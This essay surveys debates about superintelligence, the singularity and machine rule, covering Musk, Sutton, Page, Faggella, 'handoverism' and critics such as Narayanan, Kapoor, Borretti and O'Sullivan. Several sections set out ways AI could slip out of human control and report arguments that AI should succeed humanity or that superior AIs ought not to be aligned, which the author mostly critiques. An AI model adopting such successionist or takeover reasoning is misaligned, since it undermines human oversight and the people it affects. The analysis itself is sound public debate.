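| Kurzweil | Yes: the singularity is "destiny" (2001) | Yes: around 2045, by merging with machines | Partly: progress escapes the control of unenhanced people, but civilization stays human (2001) |
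| Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil | Yes for full automation; they don't discuss superintelligence (2025) | An unprecedented age of invention, with no break predicted (2025) | — |
| Altman | "Close" (2025), with no claim that nobody could stop it | Yes: it has begun (2026) | Rejects: AI should do what people collectively want (2025) |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | — | Nearly: "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as Axios quotes him (2026) | — |
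| Amodei | Stopping is unrealistic (2026) | Rejects a sudden one (2024); prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios (2026) | Rejects: a danger to prevent (2026) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | — | — | Leans against: AI has no motives of its own and must stay that way, as Fortune quotes him (2026) |

Nobody in the table clearly holds all three beliefs. Belief in the singularity is the most common, though Altman and Kurzweil mean very different things by the word. Some also believe superintelligence is inevitable, but most of them allow that it could be delayed. The company leaders who have taken a position on machine rule oppose it, which is unsurprising because they have to sell their products to the public.

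Kurzweil comes closest to predicting rule by machines. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people could pull the plug. Taken alone, this reads as a prediction that machines will take control from people. But he also expected the new intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological, and to need only a trivial part of their powers to satisfy them. He expects most people to merge with the machines, so he doesn't see this as rule by something alien. "It did not come from Mars", he says of AI in Fortune's collection. "We created that." Whether he believes in machine rule therefore depends on whether a person who is mostly machine still counts as one of us. Either way, someone who declined to merge could no longer overrule the minds that made the decisions.

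Vinge thought the rivalry to develop the technology was unstoppable and doubted that humans could control the result. In his comment on Modis's chapter, he still counted himself among the extreme techno-optimists, meaning that he expected the technology to succeed. He had "only intuition and hope" about what would follow at the largest scales, and his 1993 paper had been far from hopeful.

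## The case for letting machines take over

Most company leaders who have taken a position on machine rule oppose it, but some people in and around the AI industry expect it, and a few look forward to it. Arguments about machine rule often conflate three claims. The first is a prediction that machines will take control. The second, successionism, is the view that AI should inherit humanity's place. The third and most modest, delegation, is the view that machines should make more decisions while people can still overrule them. Evidence about technology can support the prediction, but it can't show that machine control would be good.

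A dispute in November 2026 shows how easily people mix these claims up. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a clash over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, some Anthropic employees believed that humanity would eventually hand its decisions to superintelligent AI, and that in certain circumstances it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called government by AI a "terrible idea". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, noted that he distinguished between machines governing people and machines doing more of the work and decision-making. Amodei can therefore reject government by AI without contradicting himself, even though his company sells AI that does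 more and more of people's work.

### Musk and the chimpanzees

In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. The editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten. "I think it is unlikely", he replied, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He clearly meant that human control was unlikely, because he went on to compare people to chimpanzees. He muddled the comparison, but his point was that if AI is much further above people than people are above chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine people in charge.

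Musk used to tell a similar story as a warning. In an older Axios interview, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that humans had become much smarter than other primates and pushed them into a very small habitat. He still expects people to end up in the weaker position, but is now more cheerful about it. He told Minton Beddoes that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. When she asked about his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity, he said the risk was "not zero". When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* pointed out that his optimism suits his interests, since his companies are building the AI and the robots.

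Intelligence can bring great power, as the chimpanzee analogy suggests. But the analogy leaves out most of what would decide the outcome between people and AI. People start with advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans. They design it, own things it needs, write the laws it has to obey and can switch it off.

Property and law can give one person power over others who are much cleverer. Someone of ordinary intelligence can own a company full of brilliant engineers and dismiss any of them, because the courts will back the owner. A superintelligent machine would start in a weaker position than the engineers, because it would be the company's property. It could still gain power through the owner, for example by giving such good advice that the owner stopped checking the advice.

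People also have the advantage of physical access, because AI runs on chips in buildings they can enter, using electricity they can cut off. This advantage would shrink if copies of a system ran in many countries or if hospitals and banks couldn't work without it, and would shrink further if robots ran the power stations.

The biggest difference is that people have some influence over AI's goals. Musk made this point himself in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and compared advanced AI to a "very smart child" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Parents can't control such a child once it grows up, he said, but they can instil values such as honesty. This is a better analogy than the chimpanzees, and it leads to a different forecast, in which people lose control but the machines may still treat them well. Developers could also try to build a machine that accepts correction,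 so that people keep control even though it is far cleverer than they are, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

A reader commenting at The Argument, an online magazine, gives the malaria mosquito as a counterexample, since humans want to eradicate it and are nowhere near succeeding. The example shows that a more intelligent species can't always do what it wants with a simpler one, which is relevant to fears of extinction. But it has little bearing on who would be in control, because mosquitoes survive without controlling humans.

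The analogy also gives no reason to expect the change within ten years. Humans were cleverer than chimpanzees for a very long time before crowding them into small habitats. Musk's forecast also depends on people giving up their advantages, or machines getting around them, within a decade. Competition could have this effect, because a company that checks every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. That is a serious argument, but it depends on how people behave and doesn't rely on the chimpanzee analogy.

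### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, has given a more careful argument. He set it out for Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
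2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to either AI or AI-augmented people is "sort of inevitable". If augmented people inherit the world, as Kurzweil expects, machines won't rule in the ordinary sense. The four steps are compatible with either outcome.

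The first step in Sutton's argument is true of the world today, but it isn't quite strong enough to rule out a collective decision to stop, as his argument requires. Countries that disagree about almost everything have still signed treaties on particular dangers, such as the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sutton needs the stronger claim that they couldn't agree on this danger.

The second step is plausible if the brain is a physical system, especially as Sutton sets no date. But his conclusion doesn't require it, because engineers already train systems whose inner workings they understand poorly, and they might reach superintelligence the same way. The third step requires that nobody stops the work and that machine intelligence doesn't level off near the human level. There is no obvious reason why it would level off there.

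The conclusion depends on the fourth step, the only one about power. The other three establish at most that superintelligence will exist and that nobody will have prevented it. The fourth generalizes Musk's chimpanzee analogy into a law. That law fits the history of species fairly well but human societies badly, since the cleverest people seldom run governments or own the most land. Sutton himself remarked later in the interview that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The few who do have influence didn't gain it by being the most intelligent people alive.

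Machines could also gain power that people can still take back. A fund manager may control billions and still be fired tomorrow. Sutton's argument for succession depends on machines becoming too powerful for people to overrule.

The best support for this comes from combining the fourth step with the first. If AI makes better decisions than people do, and companies and armies that rely on it beat those that don't, each of them has a reason to hand over a little more control. No common authority can make them all keep a human check. This argument doesn't require a law of nature about intelligence, but it assumes that the machines' advantage is large and that keeping human checks is a serious disadvantage, and both assumptions could be false. It makes succession likely under some conditions, but not inevitable.

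Patel accepted all four steps and added that succession could lead to many futures. Sutton had already said that some outcomes would be good and others bad, so he doesn't treat the prediction as a recommendation. But he encouraged people to think positively about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he would consider success a triumph. He also asked listeners to "take the point of view of the universe". He described how dust formed stars, planets gave rise to life, and living things now design other intelligent things. Animals and people make copies of themselves without understanding how their minds work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. In the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends embracing this step with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

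His pride in understanding depends on the second step. If engineers build superintelligence without knowing how it works, the machines may still take over, but the transition from copying to design that he celebrates will be incomplete. Patel worried about handing so much power so fast to "entities we don't fully understand".

Sutton said that people could choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that people shouldn't feel entitled to keep control just because they were here first. He also said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, because if succession will happen whatever people want, those who object will have it imposed on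 them.

### Page, Faggella and the "worthy successor"

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most famous person linked to successionism, but his views are known mainly from other people's accounts of what he said. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, relays the passage from a Wall Street Journal essay. The phrase combines a prediction with a value judgement, though natural events, such as most past extinctions, are not necessarily desirable.

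Musk's version is harsher. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his 2026 testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of this remark (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and wanted to show that he had founded it to protect people. Tegmark also says that Page welcomed digital life, but the remark about extinction rests on Musk's word.

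Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues openly that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. Worthiness is a condition, since an unworthy successor would be a disaster by his own standards. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands him to mean that people should preserve and expand "potentia", roughly the spark of life, and that they have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The astronomer Martin Rees set a different condition in an interview with Faggella, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

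Faggella also hosts discussions of what should come after humanity. His "Worthy Successor" symposium in June 2025 drew about 100 people to a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reported from an invitation-only symposium on the same theme, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel writes that the successionists think AIs could become people's moral superiors, and that it would then be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. She calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists.

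AI successionism goes well beyond saying that machines deserve kindness. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, writes that many people who want posthuman beings to replace ordinary humans reject AI successionism, because they want those beings to be transformed versions of themselves, perhaps with their minds uploaded to computers. People who don't want to be uploaded might see little difference between the two views.

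### Does moral worth depend on biology?

The moral argument for successionism starts from the principle, shared by many of its opponents, that a being matters because of what it can experience or care about, not what it is made of. If a machine could suffer as a person does, its suffering would be just as bad. Denying this because the machine is made of silicon would be like discounting a person's pain because of their skin colour.

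Successionists go further, arguing that if machines could have richer experiences than people, or be wiser and kinder, a world full of them might contain more of what matters than a human world does. In that case, insisting on a human future might seem like favouritism. Sutton told the Wall Street Journal that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be "OK" for them to go. He had said earlier, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

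Shapiro, who once held the successionist view and now rejects it, adds that people are organic machines and that no law of science makes them superior to other machines. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only flesh could think or feel, but it doesn't show that any particular machine feels.

The first serious difficulty is that examiners can test intelligence by setting problems but have no comparable test for experience. A system that has learned from human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. If the successors had no experiences, they might fill the galaxy with science and engineering that nobody enjoyed, and by the successionists' own principle almost everything of value would be gone. Rees acknowledges this in his condition. Since nobody could reverse human extinction, the uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, though a successionist could answer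 that if the machines' lives would be very good, delaying them would also be a loss.

People now alive have claims of their own. A family that would get more joy from a house than its owner does still may not throw the owner out. Similarly, the happiness of possible future machines doesn't obviously entitle anyone to end or take over the lives of existing people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this should be a crime.

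*Why I am not a successionist* answers the comparison with children by distinguishing descendants from replacements. Humans are descendants of apes, but llamas would have been replacements if chimpanzees had raised them for meat and the llamas had grown clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The essay allows that a worthy successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects replacing humanity just because the successor would be better. Parents who put their own child first needn't believe that the child is worth more than other children, and people may be entitled to a similar loyalty to humanity, even if a successionist can call it a bias.

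The weakest part of the successionist case is the step from "more intelligent" to "entitled to rule". Even beings that knew more than people, or mattered more, would still need a right to govern them. A patient can refuse an operation even though the doctor knows far more about medicine, and democracies don't give clever citizens extra votes. Expertise is a reason to listen to someone, but the authority to decide usually comes from the consent of those who must live with the decision. Arguing that machines would be morally superior, rather than just more intelligent, may not solve the problem, because a morally superior being might well think it wrong to rule people without their permission.

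Landymore objects that successionists call humanity expendable while giving it a grand cosmic role as the stepping stone to something greater. This is a fair criticism of their claims about cosmic evolution, since the universe has no point of view for anyone to take. It doesn't apply to the simpler argument about welfare, which doesn't assume a cosmic purpose.

### Handover to a benevolent machine

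A milder proposal got much more attention in late 2026. "Handoverism" is the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) defines it as the idea that people "will, or should" hand over control, which again combines a prediction with a value judgement. The writer Scott Alexander described five versions, from "Kemalist AI" to "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours "God". In that version, people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their values, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

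The case for handover would be strong if a machine were wiser than any government and wanted only what was good for people, since it would presumably make fewer terrible mistakes. Handoverists can also argue that the alternatives are worse, since superintelligence under human control could make a small group of humans all-powerful. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes handover but finds every other plan either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. His argument supports that option as much as it supports handover.

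Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" leaves open whose satisfaction would count. Amodei objected, in the reply that Castro reported, that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to govern themselves. This principle would rule out an unelected machine even if it governed well.

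Delegation would bring many of the same benefits with less risk. If an AI that sets hospital budgets does it well, patients gain. Officials can replace it if it does badly, so they don't need to be certain in advance that it is benevolent. However, a comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is necessary if people are ever to take back control, but probably not enough, because the institutions may atrophy. Officials who haven't set a budget for twenty years may no longer know how. Anyone who defends delegation as a safe middle course therefore has to explain how people would stay in practice.

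### How many people believe this

Nobody has a reliable count of successionists. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, but he names nobody in the quotation, and Landymore notes that Sutton, the most distinguished advocate, doesn't run a big company. Musk may be moving toward successionism. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace people, though he didn't quite say so.

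Handover seems to have more support. Teslo found successionism rare in San Francisco but handover "alarmingly common", even among people who work to keep humanity alive. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and calls it extremely unpopular with the general public. Teslo's figure is an impression, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Carson's protest also shows that people can attend a symposium without being believers.

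*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas may spread among people who build AI because working on something that might destroy humanity is less painful if they see the destruction as heroic or inevitable. This could explain the belief's popularity among AI researchers, but it wouldn't show that the belief is false. If the explanation is right, the researchers who fear AI most should also be the most tempted by successionism, though nobody seems to have tested this.

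## The critics' case

Critics of these beliefs disagree with one another almost as much as with the optimists. Some take superintelligence so seriously that they want governments to prohibit it. Others expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm. A third group thinks talk of superintelligence, including warnings about it, mainly helps the companies that build AI.

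### Possible and profitable, but not certain

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) agrees with the optimists that, because evolution can't plan ahead, it is reasonable to expect that engineers can build something better, faster and cheaper than a brain. He denies only that they are bound to do so. His first objection is that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and over a million years almost anything will happen. Arguing that people should build superintelligence today because it will come eventually is like arguing that one may as well die now because everyone dies someday.

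Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. For example, someone might claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He thinks both claims are false because so few people could do the work. By his count, two companies in one city lead the field, each advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars, and a small set of researchers keeps moving between them.

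This is a good argument against strong inevitability over five or ten years, since a government can easily find two companies and regulate them. It is weaker over longer periods, because computing gets cheaper and many companies may eventually be able to afford what only a few can now. The count of two also leaves out Google, although Borretti names its laboratory, DeepMind, among the places researchers move between.

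The journalist Garrison Lovely takes a similar view in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He allows that nobody can rule out AGI over many millennia, but thinks it matters a great deal whether it takes five years or a hundred. He mainly criticises effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that derives the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. Its manifesto says of technology and capital, "This engine cannot be stopped". This is a pure case of strong inevitability, and the physics doesn't support it. Under the second law, disorder in an isolated system never decreases overall, and that holds whether or not anyone builds data centres.

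The argument from profit is more serious. Superintelligence might be worth trillions of dollars, and it is hard to imagine everyone giving up that much money. Borretti answers that people wouldn't get the money, because he expects them to lose control of the machines and to matter as little to the new economy as an ant colony mattered to the armies at Verdun. But this would deter only investors who share his forecast, not a company that expects to keep control of its product and profit from it.

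He also points out that rich societies often give up profitable things, and regulate even house-building so heavily that little gets built. Housing is a better example than nuclear power, because it has no substitute. But a town that blocks new houses doesn't have to worry about a military rival that builds them.

People who say that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Borretti replies that the Chinese can understand the danger as well as Americans can. If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side would gain by building it.

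Governments act on what they believe, though. Suppose a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is p, and expects to gain G by winning and to lose L in a catastrophe. If its rival holds back, it does better to hold back too only when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. At p = 10%, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain, and a government that fears extinction would easily put the loss that high. At p = 0.1%, it has to be more than 999 times the gain. If the government expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway, it gains little by holding back. Borretti's answer therefore works only if both governments fear the technology and each can check what the other is doing.

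### What repeated invention shows

Mechanize's argument for inevitability rests on inventions that several people made independently. Drago replies with inventions that people made and then lost, or never made at all. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state, because people there solved problems of cooperation in other ways.

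Drago also thinks no evidence could refute the argument as Mechanize states it. If people don't develop some possible technology, a determinist can always say it must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism, but Mechanize could answer it by listing in advance which technologies are decisive, and the list would surely include AI.

Drago's best evidence comes from the history of AI. Google published the research behind today's language models when secrecy would probably have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work, and most people inside the company didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago concludes that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. If he is right, different choices could have delayed it by decades.

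Mechanize estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years after enough computing power became available. Lovely contrasts this with the much smaller GPT-2, saying that enough computing power for it went unused for more than a decade because nobody knew whether it was worth doing. If both are right, the delay shrank from more than a decade to about two years once people believed that large models would repay the cost. The date of an invention would then depend on people's expectations as well as on the available hardware.

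Drago and Lovely have shown that the date of an invention can move a long way, which refutes the claim that AI must arrive on schedule. They haven't shown that people can refuse an invention on purpose. Medieval builders, for example, didn't decide to do without good concrete. To refute strong inevitability, Drago and Lovely would need cases in which people badly wanted a technology, could have built it, and agreed not to.

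Someone can accept most of Mechanize's determinism and still reject its conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that not all water reaches the valley floor, since some has sat in glaciers for a million years. It also argues that the route matters. In its example, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

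### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the most prominent expression of the view that people can choose whether to build superintelligence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and more than 70,000 people have signed its statement. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a provably safe superintelligence would need the public's consent.

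Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The first signatories ranged from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It would still stop the work until both conditions were met.

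*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may have no view about a race.

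The organisers say they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts oppose a rush. This is a sensible way to attack the argument that others will build it if we don't. People who privately doubt that the race is wise may keep racing because they think everyone else is committed to it. A public list shows them how many others share their doubts. But the statement doesn't say who would enforce a prohibition, and a government that wants to race can ignore a list of names.

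### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They chose the word "normal" to reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as a separate species. Many readers took it to mean "unimportant", so they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a normal technology doesn't have to be mundane or predictable.

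Some critics divide what is often called "AI progress" into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a tool that searches case law. Adoption is a law firm's decision to use the tool, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the others. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they had rearranged the whole factory around it, which took about 40 years.

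Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) gave two reasons for doubting it. First, some tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Nobody will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, for example, because tiny errors grow too fast. He thinks people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks. Second, in most other tasks, learning and tools, rather than biology, hold people back. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too, and he thinks people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone.

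The first reason holds only if the limit is close to human performance in most fields. In chess the limit was much higher, and programs now play far better than any world champion. Chess also counts against the second reason, because a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes its play worse. Most work is much less tidy than chess, and Narayanan may be right about most of it. But he needs a reason to expect that people will always have something to add.

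His example of medicine is more convincing. New treatments need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. Like Kelly's point about slow experiments, this counts against a sudden singularity in daily life, but not against superintelligence. An AI that designed better drugs than any chemist would still far exceed the chemists while its drugs were in trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of human work. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. His team's measurements suggest that AI still needs an operator because its reliability has lagged behind its accuracy. Over about two years, the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five or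 ten percentage points. If an agent that gets 70% of tasks right always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can safely hand those tasks over, but if it might fail unpredictably on any task, somebody has to check everything.

This is a reason to supervise machines for now, but it will weaken if their reliability catches up. After that, people would keep control only if they chose to. Narayanan acknowledges that control is "not guaranteed". He argues that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, even if the AI shared human values. He expects that preventing it will take hard political work.

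### What the results of 2026 refuted

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic about how much of its AI development it had automated. He denied that the chart showed an intelligence explosion was close. He wrote that handing tasks to AI isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-define work between the tasks. This makes people a bottleneck, which he welcomes because it gives them places to step in.

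He made one exception, for a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors without people. He said this could upset the balance of control, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. In 2025, he and Kapoor had written that people could keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Regulating one kind of research may not count as drastic, but it brings him closer to the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence. He made a similar reservation in his keynote, where he defended the "normal technology" framework "unless and until" some break in the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past.

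Both statements came before the autumn's results. In July, he had said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the Eureka moments of great science, when somebody finds a surprising connection between distant fields. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published in August, called the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but acknowledged that one had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that summer that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

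The claim that AI can't produce new knowledge is therefore false. So is the claim that it is nowhere near experienced mathematicians, at least at proving theorems. Narayanan's remark about Eureka moments also looks less convincing now, although he allowed for exceptions in narrow fields and a person guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

His distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks has held up better. He expects AI to improve fastest where somebody can check the answer, and a computer can check every line of a formal proof. Nobody can check as quickly whether a research programme is worth ten years' work or whether a law is wise. The proofs are also weak evidence about diffusion, since a mathematician can use a new theorem without any hospital or factory changing.

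Some sceptics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether it is possible. He thinks it would take many technical innovations and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Success in mathematics doesn't refute him, because a superintelligence would have to excel in nearly every field. But people are bad at judging how many innovations a goal still needs, and few would have guessed in August that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled three months later.

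People who fear superintelligence find the "normal technology" view too comfortable. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The two sides also disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, while the signatories of the Statement think that going without such measures could be fatal if it is not. The choice between these policies depends a good deal on how likely each error is and whether it could be undone.

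### Who gains from the prophecy

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that belief in superintelligence benefits AI companies. When their leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He argues that by warning that AI might destroy humanity, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, which attracts money and makes ordinary regulation look trivial.

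O'Sullivan calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, executives say that AGI is 5 to 20 years away, which is near enough to justify huge investments now and far enough away that they won't soon be held to account. Investors then fund the work, and researchers go where the money is. Governments hesitate to intervene for fear of harming their own companies, while other kinds of AI research are underfunded. Investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, but the public bears much of the cost if they don't. Fisher and Severini made a similar argument about competitors who race because they believe AGI is coming, but O'Sullivan thinks that people with something to gain encourage the belief.

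Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, people neglect the harm that AI does now. Handheld devices direct the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers and time their breaks. Hundreds of thousands of poorly paid people, mostly in the global South, look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, and citizens' assemblies to decide whether a city may use facial recognition.

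His evidence that fear of future AI crowds out attention to present harm is mixed. He cites an American executive order that set its strictest requirements for the largest models, but President Trump had revoked it eleven months before the essay appeared. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, but concedes that it tries to regulate present harms, and a government can address both present and future ones. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

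In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) look at ideology rather than money. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which also aimed to produce superior beings, and argue that some of its discriminatory attitudes survive.

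Their practical argument doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, but a system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. The critics urge researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead. Even an admirer of the seven movements could accept this reason for caution, although it doesn't show that a general system is impossible to build.

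Other critics focus on the language. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype both rely on broken metaphors that mislead lawmakers. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) compares the expectation of AGI to religious doctrine about the end of the world. Such critics don't necessarily side with Narayanan and Kapoor, and *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) argues for rejecting the word "normal" as well.

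### What a speaker's interest shows

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Oil companies, for example, profit from the true belief that cars need fuel. To show that a belief in superintelligence is false, a critic has to show that the machines won't work as predicted, and facts about Altman's shares can't show that. Likewise, even if Gebru and Torres are right that eugenicists had similar ideals, the forecast that AI will surpass people could still be correct.

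A speaker's interests affect how much weight their claims deserve. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chief executive would announce that AGI is close if it were, and an 80% chance if it weren't, because the announcement pleases investors either way. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was close should raise that estimate only to about 53% after the announcement. An admission that hurts the speaker is better evidence, and so is anything outsiders can check, such as a machine-checked proof, which is valid no matter who profits from it.

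Self-interest can also explain how people act on a belief. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as central to the companies' pitch to investors, which would help to explain why so much money goes into general systems. This investment makes AGI more likely. O'Sullivan therefore has a strong argument that the future depends on who funds what. That counts against strong inevitability, but not against weak inevitability, which assumes that present incentives continue.

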